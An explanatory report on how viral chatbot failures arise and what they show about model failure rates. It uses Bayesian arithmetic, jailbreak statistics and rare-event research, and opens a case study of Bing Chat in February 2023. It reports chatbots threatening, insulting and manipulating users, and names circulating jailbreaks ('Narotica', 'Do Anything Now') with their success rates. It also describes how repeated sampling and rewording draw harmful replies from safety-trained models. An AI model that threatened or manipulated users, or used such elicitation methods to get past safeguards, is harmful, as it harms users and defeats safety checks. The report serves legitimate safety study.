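# Viral chatbot failures: how mass use and social sharing produce them, and what they show about the models

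## How a private chatbot exchange becomes public evidence

A viral chatbot failure is a reply that a user finds wrong, offensive or bizarre and posts online, and that then spreads through social networks and the press. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that developers train on very large amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly. Several such failures have become international news since Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in early 2023. Bing's chatbot produced threats against users, Google's Gemini generated images of Black soldiers in Nazi uniform, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced praise of Hitler. People who saw these outputs in the news could not work out a failure rate, because they did not know the denominator, the number of conversations, prompts or users among which the failure occurred.

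In 2023, Kevin Roose, a technology reporter at the *New York Times*, published an account of an unsettling conversation with Bing's chatbot. *AI Gossip* (Krueger and Osler, 2025) recounts that friends and readers afterwards kept sending him screenshots in which other chatbots gave hostile answers to questions such as "How do you feel about Kevin Roose?" In one of them, Llama 3, a model from Meta, wrote several paragraphs on his failings and ended with "I hate Kevin Roose".

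If that screenshot is genuine (some viral ones are not), it shows that Llama 3 can produce this text in at least one setting. It doesn't show whether the next person to ask would get the same reply, or what the user had typed beforehand. Several people sent Roose hostile replies from several companies' models, which is slight evidence that others would get similar ones. But people who got a polite summary of his career had no reason to send it to him.

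### One reply and the tendency behind it

A language model does not hold a fixed answer to each question. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The chatbot's software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

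P(reply | context) = P(t₁ | context) × P(t₂ | context, t₁) × P(t₃ | context, t₁, t₂) × …

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens in order. Two people who type the same words can get different replies because the draws come out differently. The formula also explains why a long rant is weaker evidence than it looks. Each token depends on the ones before it, so once the software has drawn a hostile opening, a hostile continuation becomes likely, and five paragraphs of abuse may rest on one improbable draw near the start. Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, though commercial services still vary somewhat at a temperature of zero, as Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, point out.

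A screenshot normally shows the question but not the rest of the "context" in the formula, which includes the system prompt (hidden instructions that the operator places before the user's message), everything the two sides wrote earlier in the conversation and, in some products, stored details about the user. Krueger and Osler mention the memory features that OpenAI and Google added to ChatGPT and Gemini, and stress that the companies want replies to differ from one user to another.

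Most readers want to know the model's disposition, meaning how likely it is to produce a certain kind of output across situations of a certain kind. A single reply is only one sample from one context. Running the same or a similar prompt many times gives a much better estimate. If a hostile reply recurs in 60 of 100 fresh attempts, that suggests a strong tendency. If it never recurs in 10,000, it was either a rare output or the product of some context missing from the screenshot. Few people who see a screenshot can run that test, so they have to judge its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the screenshot would be if the tendency were strong than if it were weak. That judgement depends heavily on how the screenshot reached them.

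### Who was asking, and how hard they tried

A chatbot failure reaches a newspaper in seven stages: someone uses the chatbot, a reply fails, the user notices the failure, captures it and posts it, other people amplify the post, and a journalist reports it. At each of the last five stages, some failures are more likely than others to get through. Together, these five stages form the sharing filter.

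The process starts with a very large number of private exchanges. OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives a figure of about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, when ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users. At that volume, a one-in-a-million reply occurs about 2,500 times a day, and only one of those needs to reach a journalist. Most of the traffic is mundane. According to BGR's *What Do People Use ChatGPT For?*, an OpenAI study of 1.5 million chats classed 49% of messages as asking for information or advice, 40% as getting a task done, and 11% as personal reflection, exploration and play.

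Viral failures come disproportionately from unusual uses of chatbots, and they differ in search effort, the number of attempts that users made before the failure turned up. In ordinary use, a person who asks for a recipe or a paragraph of code isn't looking for a failure, but the requests of a hundred million such people together amount to a very thorough search. Other users probe playfully, asking whether the chatbot is conscious or what it feels about a certain reporter, to see how it responds. Such questions make up a small part of all use, so the failure rate within them (a conditional failure rate) can be high while the overall rate hardly changes.

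Other users set out to provoke the chatbot. In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 publicly shared conversations from five chatbot services and found on all five that conversations with more toxic user messages also had more toxic replies. This correlation doesn't show which side started it. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) extracted more than 30,000 dialogues from screenshots on Reddit forums for companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI, and recorded the turn at which each side's text first crossed a high threshold for harm. At the first turn, users led in every category, with 827 first instances of harassment against 679 from chatbots. At the second turn, chatbots led in harassment, 780 to 529. Chu and colleagues interpret this as users starting and chatbots playing along. That is plausible, but the typical screenshot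 shows only about five turns and may not start at the beginning of the conversation.

Provoking a chatbot becomes easy once a working prompt is in circulation. The best public evidence is *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a log of about a million conversations collected by offering people free access to ChatGPT's models in return for permission to publish. Many of the jailbreaks in the log (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training) were exact copies of texts already online. The seven most prominent appeared 9,845 times in total. One of them, "Narotica", was used 3,903 times by only 211 people, and an automatic classifier flagged the chatbot's reply as toxic in 62% of cases. For the better-known "Do Anything Now", the figure was 16%.

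A hundred posts that all use the same prompt amount to one discovery, and they are almost no evidence of what happens when a user types something else. They do roughly replicate the original result, since a prompt that works for hundreds of strangers did not succeed the first time by luck. But the public record overrepresents the successes. Five in six attempts with "Do Anything Now" produced nothing that the classifiers flagged, and users have little reason to post those.

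### Failures that leave no complaint

Sharing also leaves far more failures hidden than it magnifies. A user has to notice a failure before taking a screenshot of it. Potts and Sudhof tried to measure how often failures occur without any sign of protest from the user. They took the English-language conversations in WildChat, removed immediate refusals and conversations that the dataset labeled adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and drew a random sample of 100,000 from the rest. The sample was mostly ordinary use, which is the least likely to produce a famous screenshot.

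They then had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, sort the conversations. Models first tagged each turn with signals such as a user's expression of frustration or a chatbot's implicit refusal. From a summary of those signals, Opus judged whether the conversation contained a failure and whether the user had shown any sign of it. It found failures in 62,557 conversations, or 63%. Of these, 79% were invisible, meaning that the user gave no overt sign of a problem, 12% were visible and 9% were mixed. In the most common patterns, the user left abruptly, the chatbot answered a different question from the one the user had in mind, or the user accepted a confident wrong answer.

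The 79% of failures labelled "invisible" drew no complaint in the transcript, but a user may still have spotted the blunder, closed the window and posted a screenshot to Reddit. In 63% of the sampled conversations, the user sent only one message, so the transcript could not contain a complaint about the reply. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at conversations with several turns, the invisible share fell to 50%, which is still large. The labels are also models' judgements. A second model, GPT-5.4, agreed with Opus on 94% of cases in a test sample, but that does not prove either was right.

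Newer models fail less, but the pattern seems to persist. Potts and Sudhof collected new replies to 2,000 single-message WildChat prompts from two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-4.1) and two Anthropic models (Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6). The failure rate dropped from 41.7% for the original replies to under 10%, and the large majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. These results also call for some caution because Opus 4.6 was both one of the tested models and the judge.

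What users catch depends largely on the subject. In the same study, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where code that does not run exposes the mistake and users often know enough to object. Mismatches between request and answer clustered in creative writing. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 American adults, showing them scenarios about a fictional chatbot and asking what had gone wrong. Participants widely recognised failures they could observe in an output, such as invented facts, but often missed those that began with developers' choices about data or release. A chatbot could therefore have a good reputation on social media and still mislead people every day about tax rules or drug doses, if they did not notice the errors.

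### What people capture and post

Screenshots favour short failures. The median dialogue in Chu and colleagues' collection had five turns, and a screenshot can show an insult far more easily than an error that takes forty messages to develop. People are then more likely to post the extreme exchanges. In 26.8% of the dialogues, text from at least one side scored above the threshold for extremely harmful content. Chu and colleagues warn against treating that figure as a rate for companion chatbots, since their material consists of "self-selected, often sensational snippets" and over-represents boundary-pushing exchanges.

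Shared conversations do not all skew in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool, which automatically flags harmful text, over WildChat, their own broad log of conversations, and ShareGPT, a collection that ChatGPT users had chosen to share. The tool flagged 5.18% of chatbot turns in WildChat, about eighteen times the 0.28% it flagged in ShareGPT.

Part of that gap comes from WildChat itself, which offered free models without an account. *Trust No Bot* (2024) cautions that this may have drawn people with sensitive or disallowed tasks. The users' messages differed even more than the replies did, with 6.05% flagged in WildChat and 0.16% in ShareGPT, so the two groups were asking for different things. Collections of shared conversations also differ from one another. Yan and colleagues, who found share links through the Internet Archive, report that the same tool flagged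 3.2% of chatbot replies, about eleven times the rate for replies in ShareGPT. No single correction factor can therefore make shared conversations representative of all conversations. People probably share links mostly because the conversation was useful and post screenshots mostly because it was funny or alarming, though the researchers in these studies didn't ask them.

Shared conversations also give a distorted picture of what people use chatbots for. The *Washington Post* analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had made public through share links and concluded, in a passage quoted by Slashdot, that people were "overwhelmingly" turning to the chatbot for advice and companionship. OpenAI's own analysis of its traffic put companionship and social or emotional matters at 1.9% of messages. Some of the gap arises because advice covers far more than companionship, but the selection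 of the conversations must also account for some of it. Reporters classified 500 of the conversations by hand, with a margin of error of 4.36 percentage points according to *chatgpt usage*. That margin reflects how well the 500 represent the 47,000 shared conversations, but not how well those represent the billions that nobody shared.

Even people who donate their chats for research are a self-selected group. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the 237 participants who donated their Character.AI logs were more often single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves than those who declined. The researchers adjusted for this with a statistical model of who donates. Nobody can make that adjustment for viral screenshots, because nobody knows who kept theirs private. Only production logs, the operator's record of real conversations, contain both the failures and the total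 number of conversations needed to calculate how often failures occur.

Posts can still reveal change over time, because if people's reasons for posting stay the same, posts misrepresent how common a problem is more than whether it is growing. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum for ChatGPT. They treat the posts as a record of what users thought worth posting, which depends on novelty and strong feeling. Questions about basic use grew rarer on the forum while the number of ChatGPT users kept growing. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30.5% of the complaints about it involved emotional engagement with the chatbot, a kind of use that made up under 2% of messages. Dai and colleagues think this gap shows how much that use mattered to people, but it also shows how much posts can differ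 from ordinary use. Yet posts about therapy and attachment had begun to rise soon after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and the paper's monitoring method would have raised an alert that October, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the matter.

### From a post to a headline

Once a failure is online, its spread depends on how other people react. On the companion forums, they were often delighted. When Chu and colleagues sorted the comments on harmful chatbot outputs by theme, humour and entertainment was the largest, with over a quarter of all topics. This approval encourages the next user to push the chatbot a little harder.

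None of the studies in this report measured how chatbot screenshots spread on social networks, but there is good evidence on news. Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024), in *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, matched 95,282 articles from four British and American news sites with the Facebook and Twitter posts that linked to them. After adjusting for other features of the articles, they found that negative ones received 91% more shares. The gap was 98% on Facebook and 34% on Twitter, or 61% on Twitter when retweets were included. The study was observational, so some unmeasured quality of negative stories could explain part of the difference. Earlier research was mixed. A Dutch study found that positivity predicted sharing more strongly than negativity did, and positive *New York Times* articles were more likely to make the paper's most-emailed list.

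There is experimental evidence for the last stage. The website Upworthy used to randomly show visitors different headlines for the same story and count the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these trials, with 53,699 headlines and more than 205 million views. In a headline of average length, about fifteen words, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one more negative word would raise the share of viewers who clicked on the average headline from 1.39% to roughly 1.42%.

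That effect is small, and it concerns only the wording of a story that an editor had already chosen. The choice of story probably has a much larger effect on what readers see, since newspapers don't report that a chatbot summarised an email correctly, but Upworthy's trials cannot show how much larger. The trials do show that editors have an incentive to use alarming words, because "threatens" will attract slightly more readers than "replies oddly to". Readers then see the most alarming description of the failure.

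A report that prints the prompt also lets thousands of readers try it, and those who succeed post results that seem to confirm the story. Publicity may also alter later models. AI researchers, including some who had worked on Bing, thought developers had probably trained other chatbots on online discussion of Roose's 2023 conversation, and that those chatbots then associated his name with the downfall of Bing's chatbot. If they were right, the hostile responses in the screenshots he received reflected a real disposition, which coverage of the earlier viral failure had helped create.

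## Calculating how much a viral failure should change a belief

A careless chatbot might fail badly in one conversation out of 10,000, and a careful one in one out of a million. A reader who sees a news story about a chatbot that threatened a user may not know which kind it is. How far the story should shift their opinion depends heavily on how many conversations people had with the chatbot before the story appeared.

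### From conversations to headlines

The calculation needs three quantities. N is the denominator, here the number of conversations, p is the failure rate per conversation, and s is the chance that a failure passes through all five stages of the sharing filter and reaches the news. If users notice half of all failures, capture a fifth of those and post half of what they capture, and if a tenth of the posts spread widely and journalists report a fifth of those, then s is 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/2 × 1/10 × 1/5, or 1 in 1,000. These fractions are hypothetical, but 1 in 1,000 is convenient for an example.

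On average, N conversations produce Np failures, of which Nps go viral. To find the chance of at least one viral failure, it is easiest to start with the chance of none. Each conversation has a probability ps of becoming a viral failure and 1 − ps of not becoming one. If conversations are independent of one another, the chance that none of them does so is (1 − ps) to the power N. For tiny values of ps this is almost exactly exp(−Nps), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, to the power x. Therefore:

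P(at least one viral failure) = 1 − exp(−Nps)

While Nps is far below 1, the chance of a headline is nearly equal to Nps, so doubling the number of conversations nearly doubles that chance. The chance is 63% when Nps reaches 1 and above 99% when it reaches 5. Beyond that point a headline is nearly certain, so even a much worse chatbot is hardly more likely to have produced one.

### The evidence in a single incident

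Someone who opens one conversation at random and finds a failure has strong evidence that the chatbot is careless. The chance of finding one was 1 in 10,000 with the careless chatbot and 1 in a million with the careful one, so the likelihood ratio is 100. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A person who thought the two kinds equally likely should now put the odds at 100 to 1 that the chatbot is careless, a probability of 99%.

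Newspaper readers have learned that at least one failure among N conversations went viral, which is different from seeing a failure in a conversation opened at random. With s at 1 in 1,000, the table gives the likelihood ratio for that news and the resulting probability of carelessness for a reader who started at 50%.

| Conversations | Expected viral failures, careless | Expected viral failures, careful | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is careless |
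|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | 0.001 | 95 | 99% |
| 45 million | 4.5 | 0.045 | 22 | 96% |
| 1 billion | 100 | 1 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 10 billion | 1,000 | 10 | 1.00005 | 50% |

A viral failure is still good evidence of carelessness at 45 million conversations, roughly the number Microsoft reported for the first month of Bing's chatbot. The careless chatbot would have a 98.9% chance of at least one viral failure by then, and the careful one a 4.4% chance. At a billion conversations, the chance is nearly 100% for the careless chatbot and 63% for the careful one. At ten billion, both are all but certain to have had one, so the same screenshot would be almost no evidence of carelessness.

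A viral failure is little evidence against a chatbot once even the careful chatbot should have had about one. That point comes at 1/(ps) conversations, or a billion in this example, where p is the careful chatbot's rate. A reader who can't do the arithmetic can still ask whether a good chatbot with this many users would probably have had an incident like this by now.

### The law of truly large numbers

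MathWorld's *Law of Truly Large Numbers* quotes Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller (1989) as saying that, with a large enough sample, "any outrageous thing is likely to happen". Their example was a coincidence that befalls one person in a million each day. In a country of 250 million people, it should happen 250 times a day and close to 100,000 times a year. Each of those people may find it uncanny, but a newspaper collecting such cases could find new ones every day.

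Scott Alexander applied the idea to news coverage in his Slate Star Codex blog post *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015). He opens with many stories of cardiologists who committed fraud, harassment and worse, then admits that he picked the profession more or less at random and knows of no evidence that its members behave worse than anyone else. The title refers to Alyssa Vance's phrase "Chinese robber fallacy", which means attacking one group over a problem that other groups have just as much. If one in a thousand of more than a billion Chinese people were a robber, a hostile writer could list a million genuine cases without any evidence that Chinese people rob more than others do.

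Alexander also asks his readers to judge, from the stories they have heard, how common police brutality is in the United States. He gives the number of officers as 100,000, then says that was a lie and tries 500,000, then a million, then ten million. Each increase lowers the implied rate of brutality, and the last figure makes it 100 times lower than the first. Most people with an opinion about police brutality never had a number of officers in mind, and surely most people who judge a chatbot from its screenshots never had a number of conversations in mind.

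The comparison with people is imperfect because everyone who uses the same version of a chatbot is talking to a copy of the same trained network. A genuine screenshot is therefore always evidence, however weak, about the network they all use, whereas a robbery is evidence mainly about the robber, since other people have characters of their own.

*Littlewood's Law and the Global Media*, an essay on the same theme, goes further, arguing that ten anecdotes about bad behaviour in a village of 100 people are informative, but ten from a world of 10 billion teach the reader "nothing, really". The last row of the table shows the same for a reader who knows only that at least one failure went viral. Most readers know a little more, though, because they have some idea how many such stories there have been.

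### Counting incidents, and counting silence

Suppose a reader follows the news closely enough to be sure that exactly one failure went viral. If viral failures occur independently and μ is the expected number, the probability of exactly k of them follows the Poisson distribution, μᵏ × exp(−μ) / k!. Dividing the careless chatbot's probability by the careful one's gives

likelihood ratio = 100ᵏ × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂))

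where μ₁ is the number of viral failures expected from the careless chatbot and μ₂ the number expected from the careful one. Each incident multiplies the ratio by 100. The exponential term pulls the other way. It represents all the conversations that could have produced a headline and did not, and it shrinks very quickly as the number of conversations grows.

At 45 million conversations, the exponential term is 0.0116. With no incidents, the evidence favours the careful chatbot by 86 to 1. Exactly one incident gives a ratio of 1.16, which is practically no evidence either way, and two give a ratio of 116 in favour of carelessness. The ratio for exactly one incident is far below the 22 in the table because the table's figure is for "at least one", which includes the several incidents that the careless chatbot would usually have produced. Two people who read the same story can therefore reasonably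 reach different conclusions if one of them knows that it was the only incident.

After a billion conversations, the careless chatbot should have had about 100 viral failures and the careful one about one, so only one incident in total is strong evidence that the chatbot is the careful one. The break-even point lies between 21 and 22 incidents. Any total below that is evidence that the chatbot is careful, even though each story seems to count against it.

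A lack of viral failures is informative only when a chatbot has been used enough that a careless one would probably have had one. After a million conversations, the careless chatbot would have had no viral failure about 90% of the time, so a clean record shifts the odds towards the careful one by a factor of only 1.1. New or obscure chatbots often have spotless reputations because they have had little use.

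Taken literally, the formula puts the odds from one incident in a billion conversations at about 10⁴¹ to 1 in favour of the careful chatbot. That number isn't credible, because the formula assumes that conversations are independent, and they are not. A faulty update or a widely copied prompt can cause thousands of similar failures on the same day, and journalists look for a second story after the first. Ten stories with one cause should count as one incident. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) also assumes independence for repeated replies to one prompt, and warns that any correlation between the replies would make its error margins too narrow.

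### When nobody knows how often failures are shared

A more serious weakness of the formula is that readers have only a vague idea of s, which the example fixed at 1 in 1,000. The formula uses only the product of p and s, so a careless chatbot whose failures go viral 1 time in 100,000 and a careful one whose failures go viral 1 time in 1,000 can both produce one viral failure per billion conversations. Readers couldn't distinguish the two even with a complete count of incidents.

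If the reader considers both values of s equally likely, the average probability of exactly one viral failure in a billion conversations is 18.4% for the careless chatbot and 18.9% for the careful one. The ratio of these probabilities is only 1.03, whereas the previous calculation gave overwhelming evidence. The reader has learned a fair amount about the product of the failure rate and s, because a careless chatbot with much-shared failures is ruled out, but almost nothing about whether the chatbot is careless or careful.

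This problem arises wherever people report only some of the events that occur, including the side effects of drugs. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (Bradshaw and Blei, 2024) describes it in the crime figures that American universities must publish. A university with few reported assaults may have few assaults, or it may have many that students rarely report. If the true number follows a Poisson distribution and each victim reports independently with the same probability, the reported number is also Poisson, with a mean equal to the true rate times the reporting probability. Every combination of true rate and reporting probability with the same product therefore fits the data equally well, a consequence that Bradshaw and Blei credit Moreno and Girón (1998) with spelling out.

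Assuming ignorance about both values doesn't help, because some standard "uninformative" starting assumptions give an infinite estimate for the true number of events. Bradshaw and Blei instead used a national survey that asks people about crimes, including crimes they didn't report to the police. Reported assaults had grown by nearly 50% between 2014 and 2018, which could have meant that there were more assaults or that people were more willing to report them. Their model suggested that reporting rates had risen over the period as a whole. For chatbots, the nearest equivalent would be production logs, or a survey that asked randomly chosen users what they had seen.

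Weaker kinds of outside information also help. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) describes earlier work in which analysts could separate the two rates if they knew of a factor that influenced only the reporting. A new "share" button might be such a factor if the company added it without changing the model. Comparisons can also remove the need to know s. If one version of a chatbot has ten viral failures per billion conversations and the previous version had one, and neither the users nor the press have changed, the new version's failure rate is about ten times as high.

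That condition is hard to meet, because s probably depends on p. News outlets favour the unusual, so a rare failure may be more likely to be reported than a common one that everyone has already seen. Attention is also limited. An editor with room for one chatbot story a week can fill it whether there are 20 failures or 20,000, so once that space is full, more failures don't produce more stories. Both effects make story counts understate the difference between a good chatbot and a bad one.

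### High failure rates in rare kinds of use

An overall failure rate is an average, and it may not match the rate any user experiences. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 runs to several hundred messages, and a chatbot fails in 1% of those conversations but in no others. Its overall failure rate is one in a million, the same as the careful chatbot's. But people who have very long conversations with it face a risk 100 times as high as the careless chatbot's average.

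A viral story often gives some information about how the chatbot was used, which makes it stronger evidence. Of a billion conversations, 100,000 would be very long. If the failure rate in those is 1%, they should produce 1,000 failures and, with s at 1 in 1,000, one viral story. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, they should produce ten failures and 0.01 viral stories. The likelihood ratio for at least one viral story from a very long conversation is about 64. The same story had a ratio of only 1.6 as evidence about the chatbot's conversations in general.

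The starting odds must also be specific to one kind of use. There are thousands of kinds, and most probably have no special weakness. If a reader thought beforehand that one kind in 1,000 had a failure rate of 1% and the rest had a rate of 1 in 10,000, a ratio of 64 would raise the probability that very long conversations have the higher rate to only 6%. That is too low to conclude that they do, but high enough to justify a test. Three hundred fresh conversations of the same kind would include at least one failure 95% of the time if the rate were 1%, and 3% of the time if it were 1 in 10,000. A single incident can therefore be very useful to a developer because it shows where to test.

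A single screenshot can also hide how many times the user tried. Many chatbots have a "regenerate" button, which replaces a reply with a new one to the same prompt. Suppose a prompt produces an offensive reply 2% of the time. A user who generates 50 replies has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of seeing at least one offensive reply, and the screenshot will show only that one. If the user asked only once, a chatbot that fails half the time would be 25 times as likely as this one to produce an offensive reply. With up to 50 attempts, it would be only about 1.6 times as likely to produce at least one.

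By the same arithmetic, five attempts that don't reproduce an offensive reply are weak evidence that the screenshot is fake, though people in online arguments often treat them as proof. Even if the user did get the reply at the first attempt, a sceptic who tries the prompt five times has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

### When one example is enough

Some claims need only one counterexample. If a company says that its chatbot never gives instructions for self-harm, a single genuine transcript refutes it, whether it came from a hundred conversations or a hundred billion. A genuine failure is impossible if p is exactly zero, so the likelihood ratio against that hypothesis is infinite. But "never" is easy to refute because few replies have a probability of exactly zero, and refuting it doesn't show whether the failure happens to one user in ten or one in ten billion.

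The transcript also has to be genuine. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a convincing fake would have circulated even if the chatbot never failed. The screenshot is then at most ten times as probable with a failing chatbot as with a perfect one, rather than infinitely more probable. Fakes can arise without anyone planning to deceive. *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* gives examples of satire and television clips that people passed on until others took them for real. A share link hosted by the company, a successful replication or an admission by the developer would remove most of the doubt.

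A single failure may also be enough to justify action when the harm is very large. A billion conversations contain about 1,000 failures with the careful chatbot and 100,000 with the careless one. If the failure is a rude remark, many people would accept the first figure and object to the second. If it is a working recipe for a weapon that could kill thousands, both figures are intolerable, and the company has to act without waiting to find out which chatbot it has. The incident is then a good reason to withdraw the product, even though it is weak evidence about the failure rate. People arguing about viral failures often confuse what an incident shows about the failure rate with whether it justifies withdrawal, with one side pointing to how bad the output was and the other to how many conversations went well.

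### Measuring rare replies directly

A developer can avoid the sharing filter by asking the model the same thing many times and counting the failures, but this takes a surprising number of attempts. A test of 10,000 conversations with the careless chatbot has a 37% chance of showing no failures. To see about ten failures from the careful one, a developer would need ten million conversations and some way of checking them. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) says that events "completely unobserved during development are likely to become prominent in deployment". A viral failure that surprises the company therefore doesn't prove that the company skipped its tests.

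Many safety tests are much smaller than that. Broadwater tested models on about 90 prompts from a public safety benchmark, using two procedures. The usual one draws three replies per prompt at a temperature of zero, and the other drew many more at temperatures of up to 0.8. Models with similar scores on the first could have substantially different failure rates on the second. If a tester makes a harmful request only once, a model that refuses it most of the time can look the same as one that always refuses it.

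In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) repeated requests many more times. They gave five openly available, safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, written plainly and without any jailbreak. First they collected one reply to each request, with the model always choosing its most probable next token. Then they drew 10,000 replies to each request at a temperature of 1. An automatic judge scored every reply for harm. The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful reply.

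| Model | One reply per request | 10,000 replies per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% figure for Llama-3.1-8B, up from 1.6%, is the share of requests for which at least one of 10,000 replies was harmful. The share of all replies that were harmful could be as low as 1 in 13,500. The effect is the same as in the regenerate button example, with 10,000 presses instead of 50. For someone judging a viral screenshot, this means that even if a model refuses such requests almost every time, a large enough crowd can still get a harmful reply to most of them.

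The judge's mistakes accumulate over 10,000 replies just as failures do. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, 63% of requests would have at least one reply flagged as harmful even if the model never gave a harmful one. But even if false alarms caused all of Olmo's 17.9%, the judge's false alarm rate would be only about 1 in 50,000. So if the judge is about equally reliable for all five models, false alarms can't explain most of Llama's 74%. The five models are small, so the percentages probably don't carry over to the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

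Small changes of wording also had large effects. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite each of 309 requests in 25 ways without changing the meaning or trying to trick the target model. The estimated probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, it rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the most effective rewrite. Someone who tries to replicate a viral failure by typing roughly what the user typed may therefore be running quite a different test, and a company that blocks only the famous phrasing may leave others that still produce the failure.

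A few thousand ordinary replies are too few to measure a probability of 1 in 8 million. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more likely, then drew samples from the altered model. To correct for the alteration, they weighted each sample by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The method matched the estimates from repeated sampling of the original model with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

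*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a weak point in this method. If the altered model seldom produces some kind of failure that the original is prone to, the few samples of that kind receive enormous weights and the estimate becomes unstable. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid using an altered model. They sample from the original and periodically shift their effort to the unfinished replies that look most likely to end in the failure.

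All of these methods start from a known prompt, whereas a company about to release a chatbot wants to predict what will happen with prompts that nobody has typed yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to do this, mostly at the AI company Anthropic and with its Claude models. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and each receives one reply, the chance of at least one failure is

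1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the earlier formula without the sharing filter and with a separate failure rate for every query. Most of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, and a small test will probably miss the worst of them. Jones and colleagues estimate the probabilities of these missing queries from the worst queries in the test. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. In that range, the score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, as expected from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics. Extending the line gives a forecast of the worst query's probability in a set 100 times as large.

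They tested the method on requests for hazardous information that another language model had written. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their settings, the forecast for the single worst query was that close 72% of the time. Forecasts with this margin of error would usually be enough to separate two chatbots whose failure rates differ by a factor of 100.

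Forecasts that are too low are worse than forecasts that are too high, because they give a developer false confidence. The forecasts for the worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) has since proposed a way to score such estimates that lets the evaluator choose how much more heavily to count underestimates.

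Jones and colleagues also found that the chance of at least one failure could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability. Such failures would be frustrating to investigate after they went viral. The company would try the user's prompt repeatedly without reproducing the failure and be tempted to conclude that the user had made it up, although it was genuine and similar failures were certain to follow.

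For most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one particular harmful text instead of sampling replies. This takes far less computation but leaves out every other way of phrasing the same answer. In a smaller experiment with real replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would elicit harmful content in more than half of its replies. Their largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the test, and going from a test to a billion conversations is a much larger extrapolation.

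The method also assumes that the public will send the same mix of queries as the testers did. Jones and colleagues point out that people who want to misuse a model adapt to it, and that users find new applications as models improve. The assumption is least reliable for a newly released chatbot, because its users are still finding out what it does.

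## Bing Chat's hostile replies, February 2023

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot next to the search box, according to Mollman (2023) in *Fortune*. The chatbot ran on a language model from OpenAI and could search the web before replying. Microsoft gave access to journalists and other testers first, then to people on a waiting list. Within a week, some of these users were posting replies in which the chatbot insulted them, threatened them or declared its love for them. They often called this side of it "Sydney", Microsoft's internal codename for the chatbot. On 17 February, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, each consisting of one question and one reply. This ended the long conversations that had produced some of the best-known screenshots.

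### Four famous exchanges

Willison (2023) collected the early examples in a blog post, *Bing*, on 15 February. In one, a Reddit user asked on 12 February where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot replied that the film had not come out yet, because it treated the year as 2022. As the user kept correcting it, it suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, complained that the user was wasting its time, and finally demanded an apology, saying "You have not been a good user." Beyond asking for cinema times, the user did little more than disagree. Willison describes twelve of the user's messages but calls them highlights, so there may have been more. He doesn't mention anyone reproducing the exchange, but he thought the screenshots were genuine because they were so consistent with what other users had posted.

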